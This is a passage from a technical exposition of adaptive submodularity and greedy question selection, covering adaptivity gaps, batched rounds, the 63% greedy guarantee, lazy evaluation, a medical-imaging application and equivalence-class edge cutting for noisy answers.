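The gap can also be large when outcomes are independent. In *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity*, Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna (2018) note that it can be of order *Q* when the goal is to reach a target value *Q* in full. Suppose one item covers all but one of 100 objects, with the missing object chosen at random, and 100 other items each cover one known object. An adaptive policy picks the large item, observes which object is missing and covers it with the second pick. A fixed order needs about 51 picks on average. If both were limited to two picks, the adaptive policy would cover 100 objects and the fixed order would cover 99.01 on average. As with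 the threshold, the fixed order does much worse only when it must reach the full target.

Under adaptive submodularity, an item's expected gain never rises as outcomes are observed. This excludes the example with the note, because reading the note raises one box's expected gain from 1/100 of the prize to all of it. But the adaptivity gap can still be large. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) constructs an adaptive submodular problem in which items belong to hidden bags of sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Picking an item reveals everything else in its bag, and the value is the number of different bags picked from. With ten bags and 1,023 items, an adaptive policy avoids the bags it has already seen and collects all ten in ten picks. Ten items chosen in advance come from fewer than four different bags on average, because the two largest bags hold three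 quarters of all items. The fixed list falls further behind as the number of bags grows.

### Asking in rounds

A questionnaire can also be partly adaptive, with several questions sent together and the next group chosen after all the answers are in. In the search for the threshold among 1,024 positions, *k* questions in one round divide the remaining positions into *k* + 1 blocks, so using a few rounds eliminates most of the questions a fixed list would need.

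| Rounds | Questions in each round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31, 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 10, 9, 9 | 28 |
| 4 | 5, 5, 5, 4 | 19 |
| 5 | 3 each | 15 |
| 10 | 1 each | 10 |

Esfandiari and colleagues bound the number of rounds for any adaptive submodular objective whose expected gains are never negative. Their policy adds items to a batch without looking at those items' outcomes. Before each addition, it compares the expected gain from choosing the next item without the outcomes to the expected gain from choosing it after seeing them. When the ratio drops below 1 − ε, the policy observes the whole batch and starts a new one. With *k* picks from *n* items, it achieves 1 − 1/*e* − ε of the value of the best fully adaptive policy in on the order of log *n* · log *k* rounds.

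The number of rounds is limited because the policy closes a batch only when each of the most valuable remaining items has a probability of at least ε/2 of losing a noticeable part of its expected gain once the batch's outcomes are known. After order log *n* rounds, probably none of these items is still as valuable as before, and after order log *k* such reductions, the remaining gains are negligible.

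The constants in this proof are so large that, for 100 picks from 1,000 items and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 37,000 rounds, while picking one item at a time takes only 100. The theorem describes how the number of rounds grows in very large problems and guarantees no saving at this size. Esfandiari and colleagues also use the hidden bags to prove that order log *n* rounds are necessary to guarantee any constant fraction of the best value. The same example shows that equal batches of *r* items can guarantee only a fraction of order (log *r*)²/*r* of the best value.

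When the goal is to reach a target in full, the cost falls steadily with each extra round. Agarwal and colleagues gave the first general trade-off for independent outcomes. With *r* rounds, the expected cost is within a factor of roughly *Q*^(1/*r*) of the best adaptive cost, apart from logarithmic terms, and no method can do much better. Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan (2021), in *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, removed this factor's dependence on the number of items and their costs. They also proved a similar result for correlated outcomes, where the number of hypotheses *s* replaces *Q* and the factor is about *s*^(1/*r*), again apart from logarithmic terms. The threshold table shows the same pattern, with 1,024^(1/2) = 32 blocks in each of two rounds and 1,024^(1/5) = 4 in each of five.

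In each round, their algorithm for correlated outcomes makes an ordered list of all the remaining questions. It scores each question by adding its expected progress towards the target to the chance of a minority answer, which would leave at most half of the hypotheses, and dividing the sum by the question's cost. Since the round's answers aren't known yet, it averages these scores over the possible answers to the questions higher up the list. The questioner then works down the list, stopping if the target is reached. Once the number of hypotheses has fallen by a factor of *s*^(1/*r*), the algorithm makes a new list. With order log *s* rounds, a version of the method identifies the correct hypothesis at a cost within order log *s* of the best adaptive policy, which matches the hardness limit for decision trees.

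Ghuge and colleagues extend the note's idea to show that the dependence on *s* is unavoidable. Ten yes/no questions identify the right item among 1,024, so a policy with two rounds needs 11 picks. With one round, the order is fixed before any answers arrive, and finding the right item takes about 512 picks on average. For more rounds, each set of ten answers determines which ten questions to ask next. Having one round fewer than this chain requires can multiply the number of picks.

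These results assume that the questioner sees each answer while working down a list and can stop partway. A laboratory that processes a whole batch at once can't do this. Agarwal and colleagues point out that, with independent outcomes, its last batch would generally have to contain every remaining item to guarantee reaching the target. Ghuge and colleagues therefore let batches fail with a small probability η, which multiplies their bound on the cost by *r*/η, where *r* is the number of rounds. With three rounds and a 10% chance of failure, the bound is 30 times larger.

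Their experiments, which use ordered lists, gave more favourable results. One dataset links 415 chemicals to 79 symptoms, and the task is to identify the chemical that made a patient ill. With equal costs, three rounds brought the average number of questions very close to log₂ 415, or about 8.7, which no policy can beat. When Ghuge and colleagues gave the questions random costs between 1 and 10, the cost fell sharply within four rounds. In artificial data with 10,000 hypotheses and 100 questions, they saw no improvement after about six rounds. However, they generated those answers at random, which makes the questions more like binary digits than threshold questions and the task easier for a fixed list. Finding the threshold among 1,024 positions in three rounds still takes up to 28 questions, almost three times as many as binary search.

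## Adaptive submodularity and the greedy guarantee, 2010

In 2008, Asadpour, Nazerzadeh and Saberi proved that greedy selection achieves 63% of the best adaptive value for sensors that work or fail independently. Golovin and Krause found a condition under which the same guarantee holds even when answers are correlated, as they usually are when they concern the same hidden fact.

### The definitions

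The model starts with a prior over complete sets of answers φ, each containing one answer to every question. When the hypotheses determine the answers, each hypothesis corresponds to one φ. ψ denotes the answers received so far, and *f*(*S*, φ) is the value of having asked the questions in *S* when the complete set of answers is φ.

The conditional expected marginal benefit of a question *e* is the amount that asking it next would add to *f*, averaged over every complete set of answers Φ that fits ψ:

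Δ(*e* | ψ) = E[ *f*(*S* ∪ {*e*}, Φ) − *f*(*S*, Φ) | ψ ],

where *S* contains the questions asked so far. Golovin and Krause define two conditions on this quantity:

- *f* is adaptive monotone if Δ(*e* | ψ) is never negative, whatever answers have come in.
- *f* is adaptive submodular if Δ(*e* | ψ) ≥ Δ(*e* | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ and possibly more, and *e* is still unasked.

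In a decision tree, the second condition means that a question's expected gain never increases from one fork to a later one on the same path.

Suppose each sensor in the six-room corridor works with probability 0.8. Sensor L covers three rooms if it works, so its expected gain at the start is 2.4 rooms. If someone installs M and it works, L can add only one room and its expected gain drops to 0.8. If M fails, L's expected gain stays at 2.4. Golovin and Krause prove that coverage is adaptive submodular for any sensors that fail independently, including sensors that fail only partly. When every item has one possible outcome, adaptive submodularity reduces to ordinary submodularity.

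### The prior and the feedback matter too

A function can be submodular for every fixed outcome without being adaptive submodular. In Golovin and Krause's counterexample, either all items are good or all items are bad, each with probability 1/2, and the value is the number of good items picked. For either outcome, each item adds a fixed amount to the value, so the function is submodular. Before the first pick, an item's expected gain is 1/2. If the first item turns out to be good, all the others must be good too, so the next item's expected gain rises to 1.

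If a separate coin toss decided the state of each item, the expected gain would stay at 1/2 and the same function would be adaptive submodular. The property therefore depends on both the objective and the prior. It is sufficient but not necessary for greedy selection to perform well. Greedy selection is still optimal in the counterexample, because all the items are identical, but it does badly in the example of the boxes and the note, because the note is worth nothing by itself. In general, no efficient method can guarantee much without the condition.

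Adaptive submodularity also depends on what the questioner observes. Suppose a company gives free samples to one person at a time and wants as many people as possible to adopt its product. Ana always persuades Ben, and Ben persuades Cleo with probability 0.9. The company gives Ana a sample and sees only whom she persuades directly. Giving Cleo a sample now has an expected gain of 0.1, because she has probably already adopted the product. If the company then gives Ben a sample and sees that he did not persuade Cleo, the expected gain from giving her a sample rises to 1.

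In their 2010 conference paper, Golovin and Krause claimed that this problem was adaptive submodular. They later withdrew the claim and published a counterexample of this form. The property holds when the company sees the whole chain of adoptions that each sample sets off, because it then learns about Cleo as soon as Ana gets a sample.

### Eliminated probability has diminishing returns

For generalized binary search, the value is the total prior probability of the eliminated hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses still in the version space that would give a "yes" have total prior probability *a*, and those that would give a "no" have *b*. Since a "yes" eliminates *b* and a "no" eliminates *a*, the expected gain is the shrinkage from Dasgupta's proof:

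*ab*/(*a* + *b*) + *ba*/(*a* + *b*) = 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*).

This is the harmonic mean of *a* and *b*. Its derivative with respect to *a* is 2*b*²/(*a* + *b*)², which is never negative, and the same holds for *b* by symmetry, so the gain never falls when *a* or *b* grows. Error-free answers only delete hypotheses, so *a* and *b* never grow during questioning, and the expected gain of a question never rises. The objective is therefore adaptive submodular. It is also adaptive monotone, because the gain is never negative. Golovin and Krause prove both properties for any prior and any number of possible answers.

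This is why, in the example of the eight illnesses, the rash question's expected elimination kept falling as a share of the prior.

Closely related measures don't have the property. The same question's expected elimination rose as a share of the *remaining* probability, because this share depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. Information gain depends on the same ratio, and for the rash question it rises from 0.93 to 0.97 bits after a "no" on travel and a "no" on fever. Maximizing information gain still has the same guarantee for yes/no questions of equal cost when value is measured in eliminated probability, because it ranks those questions in the same order as expected elimination does.

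Counting the eliminated hypotheses, instead of adding up their probabilities, gives an adaptive submodular objective when the priors are equal, but not always when they are unequal. Suppose there are four hypotheses, and a question separates W, X and Y from Z. If all four are equally likely, the question eliminates 1.5 hypotheses on average, and 1.33 once another question has ruled out W. But if W has probability 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the average rises from 1.10 to 1.33 once W is ruled out, and adaptive submodularity doesn't allow a question's expected gain to rise as answers come in. Zhuo and Nagarajan's rule maximizes this count, so the guarantee for adaptive submodular objectives doesn't cover it when the priors are unequal.

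### The guarantee for a fixed number of questions

Golovin and Krause prove that if an objective is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, greedy selection of *k* questions achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best *k*-question policy. The comparison includes adaptive policies of any complexity.

Let *V* be the best policy's expected value, and let *v* be the expected value that greedy selection has reached after some number of questions. Suppose a questioner asks these greedy questions, then follows the best policy from its beginning, ignoring the earlier answers. This questioner asks everything the best policy would ask, plus the greedy questions. By adaptive monotonicity, the extra questions don't lower the expected value, so the total is at least *V*. Following the best policy after the greedy questions therefore adds at least *V* − *v* on average.

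The next step is to bound how much the second part can add. Given the answers ψ from the greedy part, let *w*(*e*) be the probability that the best policy then asks question *e*. When it does, the questioner has already received all the answers in ψ and perhaps some others. By adaptive submodularity, the expected gain of *e* is then at most Δ(*e* | ψ), so *e* contributes at most *w*(*e*)Δ(*e* | ψ) in expectation. The best policy asks at most *k* questions, so the probabilities *w*(*e*) sum to at most *k*. The second part therefore adds at most *k* times the largest Δ(*e* | ψ), which is the expected gain of the next greedy question.

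The next greedy question therefore gains at least (*V* − *v*)/*k* on average over all possible answers. As in the 1978 proof for sets, each greedy question leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/*k* of the shortfall *V* − *v*, so after ℓ questions at most (1 − 1/*k*)^ℓ ≤ *e*^(−ℓ/*k*) of the initial shortfall remains.

Asadpour and Nazerzadeh needed independent outcomes for the second step. Adaptive submodularity replaces independence because, under it, no answer can make a question more valuable.

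The table shows the share of the best policy's value that the theorem guarantees when greedy selection is allowed fewer or more questions than the best policy.

| Greedy questions | Share for *k* = 10 | Share for any *k* |
|---|---|---|
| half of *k* | 41% | 39% |
| *k* | 65% | 63% |
| 2*k* | 88% | 86% |
| 3*k* | 96% | 95% |

In the corridor with unreliable sensors, greedy selection installs M first because its expected gain of 3.2 rooms is the largest. With a second sensor, greedy selection covers 4.32 rooms on average. The best two-sensor policy installs L first, then R if L works or M if L fails, and covers 4.96 rooms on average. Greedy selection falls short of that value by 35% after one sensor and 13% after two, within the proof's limits of 50% and 25%.

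Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee more than a 1 − 1/*e* fraction of the optimal value for all adaptive submodular problems, because these problems include ordinary coverage, which has the same limit.

However, a guarantee on eliminated probability is weak when the goal is to identify a hypothesis. In the search for a threshold among 1,024 positions, the best policy eliminates 99.9% of the probability with ten questions. The theorem guarantees that greedy selection eliminates about 65% with ten questions, which is less than the 75% eliminated by two even splits. With twenty questions, the guarantee still allows about 125 hypotheses to remain on average. Generalized binary search finds the answer in ten questions in this example, so the theorem greatly understates its performance. A useful bound on the number of questions needed for certainty requires a separate argument, and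 Golovin and Krause's first version of that argument contained an error.

### Budgets with unequal costs

When questions differ in cost, Golovin and Krause divide each question's expected gain by its cost and obtain the same 63% guarantee. In this version of the theorem, if the remaining budget covers only a fraction of the next question's cost, the policy asks the question with probability equal to that fraction. The policy therefore stays within the budget on average, but not in every run.

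This makes a large difference when one question uses up most of the budget. Suppose the budget is 100, question A costs 1 and gains 1, and question B costs 100 and gains 50. Greedy selection starts with A, which gains more per unit of cost, and has 99 left. Under a strict limit it can't ask B, so it ends with a value of 1 when 50 was possible. Under the theorem's rule it asks B with probability 0.99 and averages 50.5. When the budget is strict, it is therefore worth checking whether a single question can cost a large part of it.

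### Approximate choices and inaccurate priors

Finding the question with the largest gain is sometimes too hard. If every question the policy asks has at least 1/α of the largest available gain, the proof still holds with α*k* in place of *k*, and the guaranteed share after ℓ questions is 1 − *e*^(−ℓ/(α*k*)). After *k* questions, the guarantee is 59% for a policy that always gets at least 90% of the largest gain, and 39% for one that always gets at least half. Asking α times as many questions brings the guarantee back to 63%.

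One can also estimate gains by simulation, drawing complete sets of answers from the posterior and averaging what each question would add. With enough samples, the absolute error is small, though it may be large relative to a gain close to zero. Golovin and Krause give a different bound for this case, in which the guaranteed value after ℓ questions falls by at most ℓε if each choice gains at most ε less than the best available one. An error of 0.01 per question lowers the guaranteed value by at most 0.1 over ten questions, which may be acceptable when the total value is close to 1 but not when it is 0.2.

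An inaccurate prior can also lead the questioner to choose the wrong question. Suppose the questioner's probability for every hypothesis is between *c* and *d* times the true probability. Golovin and Krause show that greedy selection with the wrong prior is still approximately greedy under the true prior, with α = *d*/*c*. If all the probabilities are within 20% of the truth, α is at most 1.5 and the guarantee is 49%.

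This calculation assumes that the value of an outcome, such as the number of rooms covered, doesn't depend on the prior. In generalized binary search, the value is the probability eliminated, which does depend on the prior. The rule compares products of the form *ab*, and both factors may be wrong, so α can be as large as (*d*/*c*)². With errors of up to 20%, this bound is 2.25, and the guarantee drops to 36%.

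Errors about rare hypotheses weaken the bound most, because it depends on ratios. If a doctor gives an illness a probability of 1% when the true figure is 10%, and scales up the other illnesses' probabilities proportionally, α is 11 even for an objective that doesn't depend on the prior. The guarantee is then only about 9%. If the doctor's prior leaves out a possible illness, *c* is zero and there is no guarantee. The actual loss may be much smaller, since an incorrect probability is harmless as long as it doesn't change which question looks best.

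### Fewer calculations

Plain greedy selection recalculates the gain of every remaining question after each answer. Choosing 50 out of 357 sensors this way takes 16,625 calculations, and each may be slow. Under adaptive submodularity, gains never rise, so a gain calculated earlier is still an upper limit on the current one. This allows a shortcut called lazy evaluation, which Minoux introduced for sets in 1978.

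The method keeps the questions in a list ordered by their most recently calculated gains. After each answer, it recalculates the gain of the question at the top. Suppose this gain drops from 0.40 to 0.30 and the next question's old gain is 0.25. No other question's gain can exceed 0.30, so the method selects the top question without recalculating the rest. If the new gain had been 0.20, it would have recalculated the second question's gain too, and continued down the list until no old gain exceeded the best new one.

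The method selects the same questions as plain greedy selection, apart from ties. Without adaptive submodularity, it could miss a question whose gain has risen since it was last calculated, such as opening the right box after reading the note.

Golovin and Krause tested lazy evaluation on 46 temperature sensors in a laboratory and 357 traffic sensors along a Californian highway. They chose sensors to reduce uncertainty about the readings at all locations, and each sensor could fail. Lazy evaluation reduced the number of calculations by a factor of about 3.5 to 7 for the temperature data and 30 to 38 for the traffic data. The savings were larger when sensors failed more often. A failed sensor provides no reading and leaves the other sensors' gains unchanged, so the next sensor on the list is already the right choice.

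The savings depend on the problem. In the example of the eight illnesses, the method saves nothing after a "no" on travel. The gains of cough, rash and fever fall from 0.48, 0.455 and 0.375 to 0.24, 0.21 and 0.25, so the method has to recalculate all three before it can choose fever.

Another way to reduce the work is to discard some questions at random before starting. In *Optimal Sampling Gaps for Adaptive Submodular Maximization*, Tang and Yuan study objectives for which the most that any policy can still gain from a given set of questions never rises as answers come in. The objective behind generalized binary search is one of these. If each question stays on the list with probability at least *r*, the best policy for the shortened list achieves, on average, at least a fraction *r* of the best value for the full list. Keeping half the questions and then choosing greedily therefore guarantees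 about 32% of the full list's best value, on average. Tang and Yuan show that shortening the list can lose a fraction 1 − *r* of the best value when only one question is useful, since a random selection misses it with probability 1 − *r*. With many similar questions, the loss should usually be much smaller.

### Bounds computed during a run

The proof can also be used to check how well greedy selection performs on a particular problem. After any set of answers, a policy with *k* further questions can add at most the sum of the *k* largest current gains. Adding this sum to the value already reached gives an upper limit on what the best policy could have achieved given those answers. This last step needs a slightly stronger form of monotonicity, in which no individual answer lowers the expected value.

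In the corridor with unreliable sensors, the two largest gains at the start are 3.2 and 2.4 rooms, so no policy with two sensors can average more than 5.6. If M works, the limit is 4 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 5.6, and if M fails, it is 0 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. Weighted by probability, these limits average 5.44. Greedy selection covers 4.32 rooms on average, so it achieves at least 79% of the best value. This bound is better than the general guarantee of 75% for two picks, and it can be calculated without finding the best policy.

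The limit from a single run can be too low. When M fails, the limit is 4.8, below the best policy's true average of 4.96, because a run that begins with a failure has worse prospects than an average one. Calculating a limit after every answer and keeping the smallest would therefore be wrong. Golovin and Krause instead average the limits along each run, which gives a valid limit in expectation. In their sensor tests, these limits were tighter than the general guarantee. Limits based on the old gains from lazy evaluation were almost as tight and need no extra calculation.

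### Gaining value early

Sometimes the questioner doesn't know when questioning will have to stop, and wants as much value as possible at every stage. Golovin and Krause score a policy for this setting by summing its expected shortfall from full value at each stage, starting before the first question. If the objective is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, the greedy policy's total shortfall is at most four times that of the best policy, or 4α times if the choices are only α-approximately greedy.

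In the eight-illness example, a complete diagnosis eliminates 0.82 of the prior probability on average, because the true illness always remains. With generalized binary search, the expected shortfall is 0.82 at the start and 0.32, 0.075 and 0.015 after the first three questions, a total of 1.23. Always asking about fever, rash and cough gives a shortfall of 0.82 at the start and 0.445 and 0.165 after the first two questions, a total of 1.43. That plan needs one question fewer in the worst case but eliminates probability later.

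The factor of 4 comes from a geometric argument that Feige, Lovász and Tetali devised for covering problems. Suppose the greedy policy's shortfall before some question is *R*, and the question gains *s* on average. The best policy can then gain at most *xs* beyond the current greedy value with *x* questions of its own, by the same reasoning as in the proof of the 63% guarantee. So during the best policy's first *R*/(2*s*) questions, its shortfall is still at least *R*/2.

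The greedy total is the sum of all the *R*s. Each *R* is the area of a rectangle with height *s* and width *R*/*s*, and the rectangles can be stacked so that each covers the range of shortfall its question removes. If the height and width of every rectangle are halved, the whole stack fits under the curve of the best policy's shortfall over time. This divides the stack's area by four, so the greedy total is at most four times the area under that curve.

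Feige and colleagues also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a factor below 4 for covering problems unless P = NP. The factor applies to the summed shortfall, not the number of questions. Once a search has eliminated all but 1% of the probability, each further question adds only about 0.01 to that sum, however many more the search needs to finish.

### A use in medical imaging, 2026

Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAP*, apply the theorem to programs that diagnose an illness from a few visible findings, such as irregular streaks in a photograph of a mole. One program examines the image and reports whether each finding is present or absent, or declines to answer. A second program requests these reports one at a time and makes the diagnosis. The first program makes mistakes but always gives the same report for the same image. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues therefore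 treat the full list of reports, mistakes included, as the hidden fact, so each report is accurate about that list.

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues use an objective that measures how far the answers have separated cases with different diagnoses. To prove it adaptive submodular, they follow the same plan as for 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*): they write the expected gain in terms of the probabilities behind each answer and show that it never falls when one of those probabilities grows. Greedy selection then achieves at least 63% of the best value for the same number of findings. They note that this guarantee concerns the value reached with a fixed number of findings, not the number of questions needed to reach a given level of certainty.

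In practice, their program has to estimate the gains from training data. If every estimate is within ε of the true gain, the chosen question can be up to 2ε worse than the best one, because the program may overestimate the chosen question's gain by ε and underestimate the best question's gain by ε. Over *k* questions, this lowers the guaranteed value by at most 2*k*ε.

Greedy selection did much better than the guarantee on a set of 1,203 knee X-rays with ten possible findings. This problem was small enough to compute the best policy exactly. Greedy selection with exact gains came within 0.25% of the best value for every number of questions, and selection with estimated gains achieved at least 98.9% of it. The value estimates were up to 4.4% too low, but this did little harm because the program only has to rank the questions correctly.

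Nahiduzzaman and colleagues also simulated a diagnosis with eight findings, two of which were informative only in combination. Greedy selection using their objective reached the best possible value of that objective for every number of questions. Greedy selection by information gain reached only 37% to 66% of the best possible information gain with two to seven questions, because neither finding in the pair looks useful until the other is known.

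But a high value on the objective doesn't always mean a more accurate diagnosis. With a single question, their method was right in 51% of the simulated cases, compared with 62% for information gain, because it began with one of the two linked findings. From three questions onwards it was right in 81% to 84% of cases, close to the 84% possible with all eight findings. When they weakened or removed the link between the two findings, information gain gave the more accurate diagnoses.

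## Answers with errors: equivalence-class edge cutting, 2010

A patient may misremember a fever, or a laboratory may mix up two samples. Generalized binary search cannot recover from such mistakes, because one wrong answer permanently eliminates the true hypothesis. Many errors are also persistent. A patient who misremembers a fever will give the same wrong answer every time, so a doctor cannot correct the error by repeating the question and trusting the majority, as would be possible if each repetition carried a fresh error. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, proposed a greedy method for persistent errors and gave the first proof, outside a few special cases, that a method of this kind comes close to the best policy.

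### Noisy copies of a hypothesis

Suppose a patient has one of two illnesses. Someone with the first should answer "yes" to each of three questions, someone with the second should answer "no" to each, and at most one of the three answers is wrong. The first illness can then produce four patterns of answers, either all "yes" or two "yes" and one "no" in any order. The second illness also has four patterns, and no pattern belongs to both.

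We can treat each pattern as a separate hypothesis, a noisy copy of the original. Each copy determines every answer the patient will give, including the mistakes, so the problem is again error-free, with eight hypotheses instead of two.

After two "yes" answers, two copies of the first illness remain, and they differ only in the answer to the third question. Both lead to the same diagnosis, so the doctor can stop without knowing which copy is the true one. The copies of each illness form an equivalence class, and the task is to ask questions until all the remaining hypotheses belong to a single class.

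Golovin and colleagues introduce the idea with a case in which exactly one of *N* answers is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Every hypothesis gets *N* copies, each with 1/*N* of its probability. Two hypotheses stay distinguishable if their correct answers differ on at least three questions. If they differ on only two, an error on one under the first hypothesis produces the same pattern of answers as an error on the other under the second. The construction also allows errors that tend to occur together, as long as one can list the possible error patterns and their probabilities.

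When many errors are possible, copies of different hypotheses often coincide, and even the full set of answers may leave the true hypothesis uncertain. In this case, Golovin and colleagues define the classes by decisions. They find the decision with the lowest expected loss for each complete pattern of answers, and group patterns with the same best decision into a class. The questioner stops when it knows which decision the full set of answers would support, although that decision can still be wrong.

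Classes are useful without errors too. A doctor who only has to choose a treatment can make each treatment a class.

### Where the usual rules fail

Suppose 100 illnesses are equally likely, only the last one requires surgery, and the doctor can test for one illness at a time. Testing for illness 100 settles the treatment immediately. But generalized binary search (GBS) rates all the tests equally, because each separates one illness from the other 99. If it tests for the illnesses in numerical order, it needs about 50 tests on average. If illness 100 is slightly rarer than the others, GBS always leaves it until last. For *n* hypotheses, GBS can therefore need about *n*/2 times as many tests as the best policy.

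GBS fails here because it ignores the classes. One remedy is to measure information gain on the classes, which here means choosing the test expected to most reduce uncertainty about whether the patient needs surgery. This rule tests for illness 100 first, but it does badly on a second problem that Golovin and colleagues constructed.

A file has a number from 0 to 1,023, all equally likely. A clerk will read out any of the number's ten binary digits, but with probability 1/2 the clerk flips every digit, reading 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. The questioner can also ask whether the clerk flips digits, or whether the file has a particular number, and the answers to these questions are always correct. Each number is a class of two hypotheses, one for each kind of clerk, so there are 1,024 classes and 2,048 hypotheses. Asking about the clerk and then about the ten digits reveals the number in 11 questions.

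Asking any one of these 11 questions first leaves all 1,024 numbers equally likely, because neither the clerk's habit nor a digit that may be reversed reveals anything about the number by itself. The information gain on the classes is therefore zero. Asking "Is it number 0?" gains about 0.01 bits, so the rule selects that question. After a "no", the same comparison applies to the remaining 1,023 numbers, so the rule tests them one by one. It needs about 512 questions on average, 47 times as many as necessary.

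Value of information, another common rule, has the same problem. It scores a question by how much the answer is expected to improve the decision made immediately afterwards, which is zero for all 11 useful questions. The proof covers every greedy rule that scores questions only by their effect on the class probabilities. Some of these rules might prefer a question that changes nothing, so Golovin and colleagues add an unlimited supply of worthless questions that score the same as the useful ones. For *n* hypotheses, the cost of these rules is at least *n*/(4 log₂ *n*) times that of the best policy, though a rule that looked two questions ahead would identify the useful questions.

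GBS, however, does well on the clerk problem because each of the 11 useful questions eliminates half of the hypotheses, so the two rules fail on different problems.

The example depends on the clerk's habit affecting all ten digits at once. Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016) point out in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* that greedy selection by information gain is provably near-optimal when the answers are independent once the class is known. They add that medical tests often violate this assumption. Results may be independent for patients with the same condition, but not for patients who need the same treatment, because those patients can have different conditions.

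### Cutting edges between classes

Equivalence-class edge cutting (EC²) draws an edge between every two hypotheses that belong to different classes and weights it by the product of their prior probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. At each step, the method asks the question with the largest expected weight of newly cut edges per unit of cost, and it stops when no edges are left. Dasgupta had earlier drawn edges between arbitrary pairs of hypotheses. EC² ignores distinctions that don't matter because it leaves out the edges within a class.

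In the following example, a doctor has to choose between two treatments for four possible illnesses.

| Illness | Prior | Treatment | Rash? | Fever? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | rest | yes | yes |
| B | 0.30 | rest | no | yes |
| C | 0.20 | rest | yes | no |
| D | 0.20 | antibiotic | no | no |

There are three edges, A–D, B–D and C–D, with weights 0.06, 0.06 and 0.04, totaling 0.16. If the doctor asks about fever, a "yes" has probability 0.6, rules out D and cuts all three edges. A "no" leaves C and D, so it cuts 0.12. The expected gain is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.144. If the doctor asks about a rash, a "yes" has probability 0.5 and also cuts all three edges. A "no" leaves B and D and cuts 0.10, so the expected gain is 0.13.

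EC² therefore selects the fever question first and needs the second question only after a "no", so it averages 1.4 questions. GBS selects the rash question first because its split is exactly even, and averages 1.5 questions if it also stops once the treatment is clear. The calculation would be the same if A, B and C were three noisy copies of one illness.

EC² also solves both of the problems above. In the surgery example, every edge connects to illness 100. The test for that illness cuts all 99 edges whatever the result, while any other test cuts about two on average. In the clerk example, asking about the clerk eliminates half of the hypotheses and three quarters of the edge weight, whereas asking "Is it number 0?" cuts only 0.3% of the weight. EC² finds the file number in 11 questions because it doesn't rescale the probabilities after an answer. When every class loses one of its two hypotheses,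 the classes remain equally likely, but the unscaled probability of each class halves, which reduces the weight of the edges between them.

### Why the gain never rises

The proof that EC² has diminishing returns follows the same plan as the one for eliminated probability. It is short when there are two classes and two possible answers. Among the remaining hypotheses, let those in class 1 that would give a "yes" have total prior probability *a*₁, and those that would give a "no" *b*₁. Define *a*₂ and *b*₂ in the same way for class 2, and let *Y* = *a*₁ + *a*₂ and *N* = *b*₁ + *b*₂. The expected weight of the edges that the question cuts is

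*a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁ + (*a*₁*a*₂*N* + *b*₁*b*₂*Y*)/(*Y* + *N*).

The first two terms come from edges whose ends imply different answers. These edges are always cut, because either answer rules out one end. The fraction comes from edges whose ends imply the same answer. For example, an edge with both ends on the "yes" side is cut only if the answer is "no", which has probability *N*/(*Y* + *N*).

The derivative of this expression with respect to *a*₁ is

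*b*₂ + *a*₂*N*/(*Y* + *N*) − *a*₁*a*₂*N*/(*Y* + *N*)² + *b*₁*b*₂*N*/(*Y* + *N*)².

Only the third term is negative, and the second term outweighs it because *a*₁ is at most *Y* + *N*. The gain therefore never falls when *a*₁ grows, and by symmetry the same is true of the other three quantities. Since answers only delete hypotheses, the objective is adaptive submodular, as eliminated probability is. It is also adaptive monotone because a cut edge stays cut.

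Golovin and colleagues prove the result for any number of classes and answers. They begin with equal priors, then handle unequal ones by replacing each hypothesis with a number of equally likely duplicates proportional to its probability. Their first proof contained an error, which Yuxin Chen and Amin Karbasi found and repaired.

Both properties hold, so the guarantee for a fixed number of questions applies. With *k* questions, EC² cuts on average at least 63% of the edge weight that the best *k*-question policy would cut.

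### The bound on the number of questions

When questioning continues until the class is certain, Golovin and colleagues published an approximation factor of 2 ln(1/*p*ₘᵢₙ) + 1, where *p*ₘᵢₙ is the prior probability of the least likely copy. The general theorem they used depends on the ratio of the total weight to the smallest weight that can remain uncut. The total is at most 1 and the lightest edge weighs at least *p*ₘᵢₙ², so the ratio is at most 1/*p*ₘᵢₙ², and the square becomes the 2 in front of the logarithm. The theorem's original proof was faulty, and the corrected constant is larger.

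Even with the published factor, errors quickly weaken the guarantee. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses without errors, each in its own class, the factor is about 15. If exactly one of 30 answers is wrong, each hypothesis has 30 copies, one for each possible error, and the factor rises to about 22. If each answer is wrong independently with probability 0.1, the factor depends on the rarest copy, which has all 30 answers wrong. It is then about 153, which guarantees nothing when there are only 30 questions to ask. For questions of equal cost, rounding the prior makes the factor depend on the number of error patterns instead of the probability of the rarest one. But if each of the 30 answers can be wrong, there are 2³⁰ patterns, and the logarithm of the number of patterns still grows in proportion to the number of questions.

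The best policy in this comparison must also be certain of the class before it stops, which can take many queries. If a decision depends on the majority of 31 equally reliable answers, no policy can be certain of it until 16 answers agree. In practice, a questioner would usually stop earlier and accept a small risk of error, a case that Chen and colleagues later analysed.

### EffECXtive, a faster approximation

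Listing every edge is slow. The clerk example has only 2,048 hypotheses but about 2.1 million edges. Golovin and colleagues avoid the list by using the fact that, for classes with total probabilities *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the weight of all the edges between them is

½[(Σ *x*ᵢ)² − Σ *x*ᵢ²].

In the two-treatment example, after a "no" on fever, each treatment has a total of 0.20, and the formula gives ½(0.16 − 0.08) = 0.04, the weight of the edge C–D. One pass through the hypotheses finds the totals for every class and every possible answer, so the time to score a question grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses. Checking every edge would take time proportional to the square of that number.

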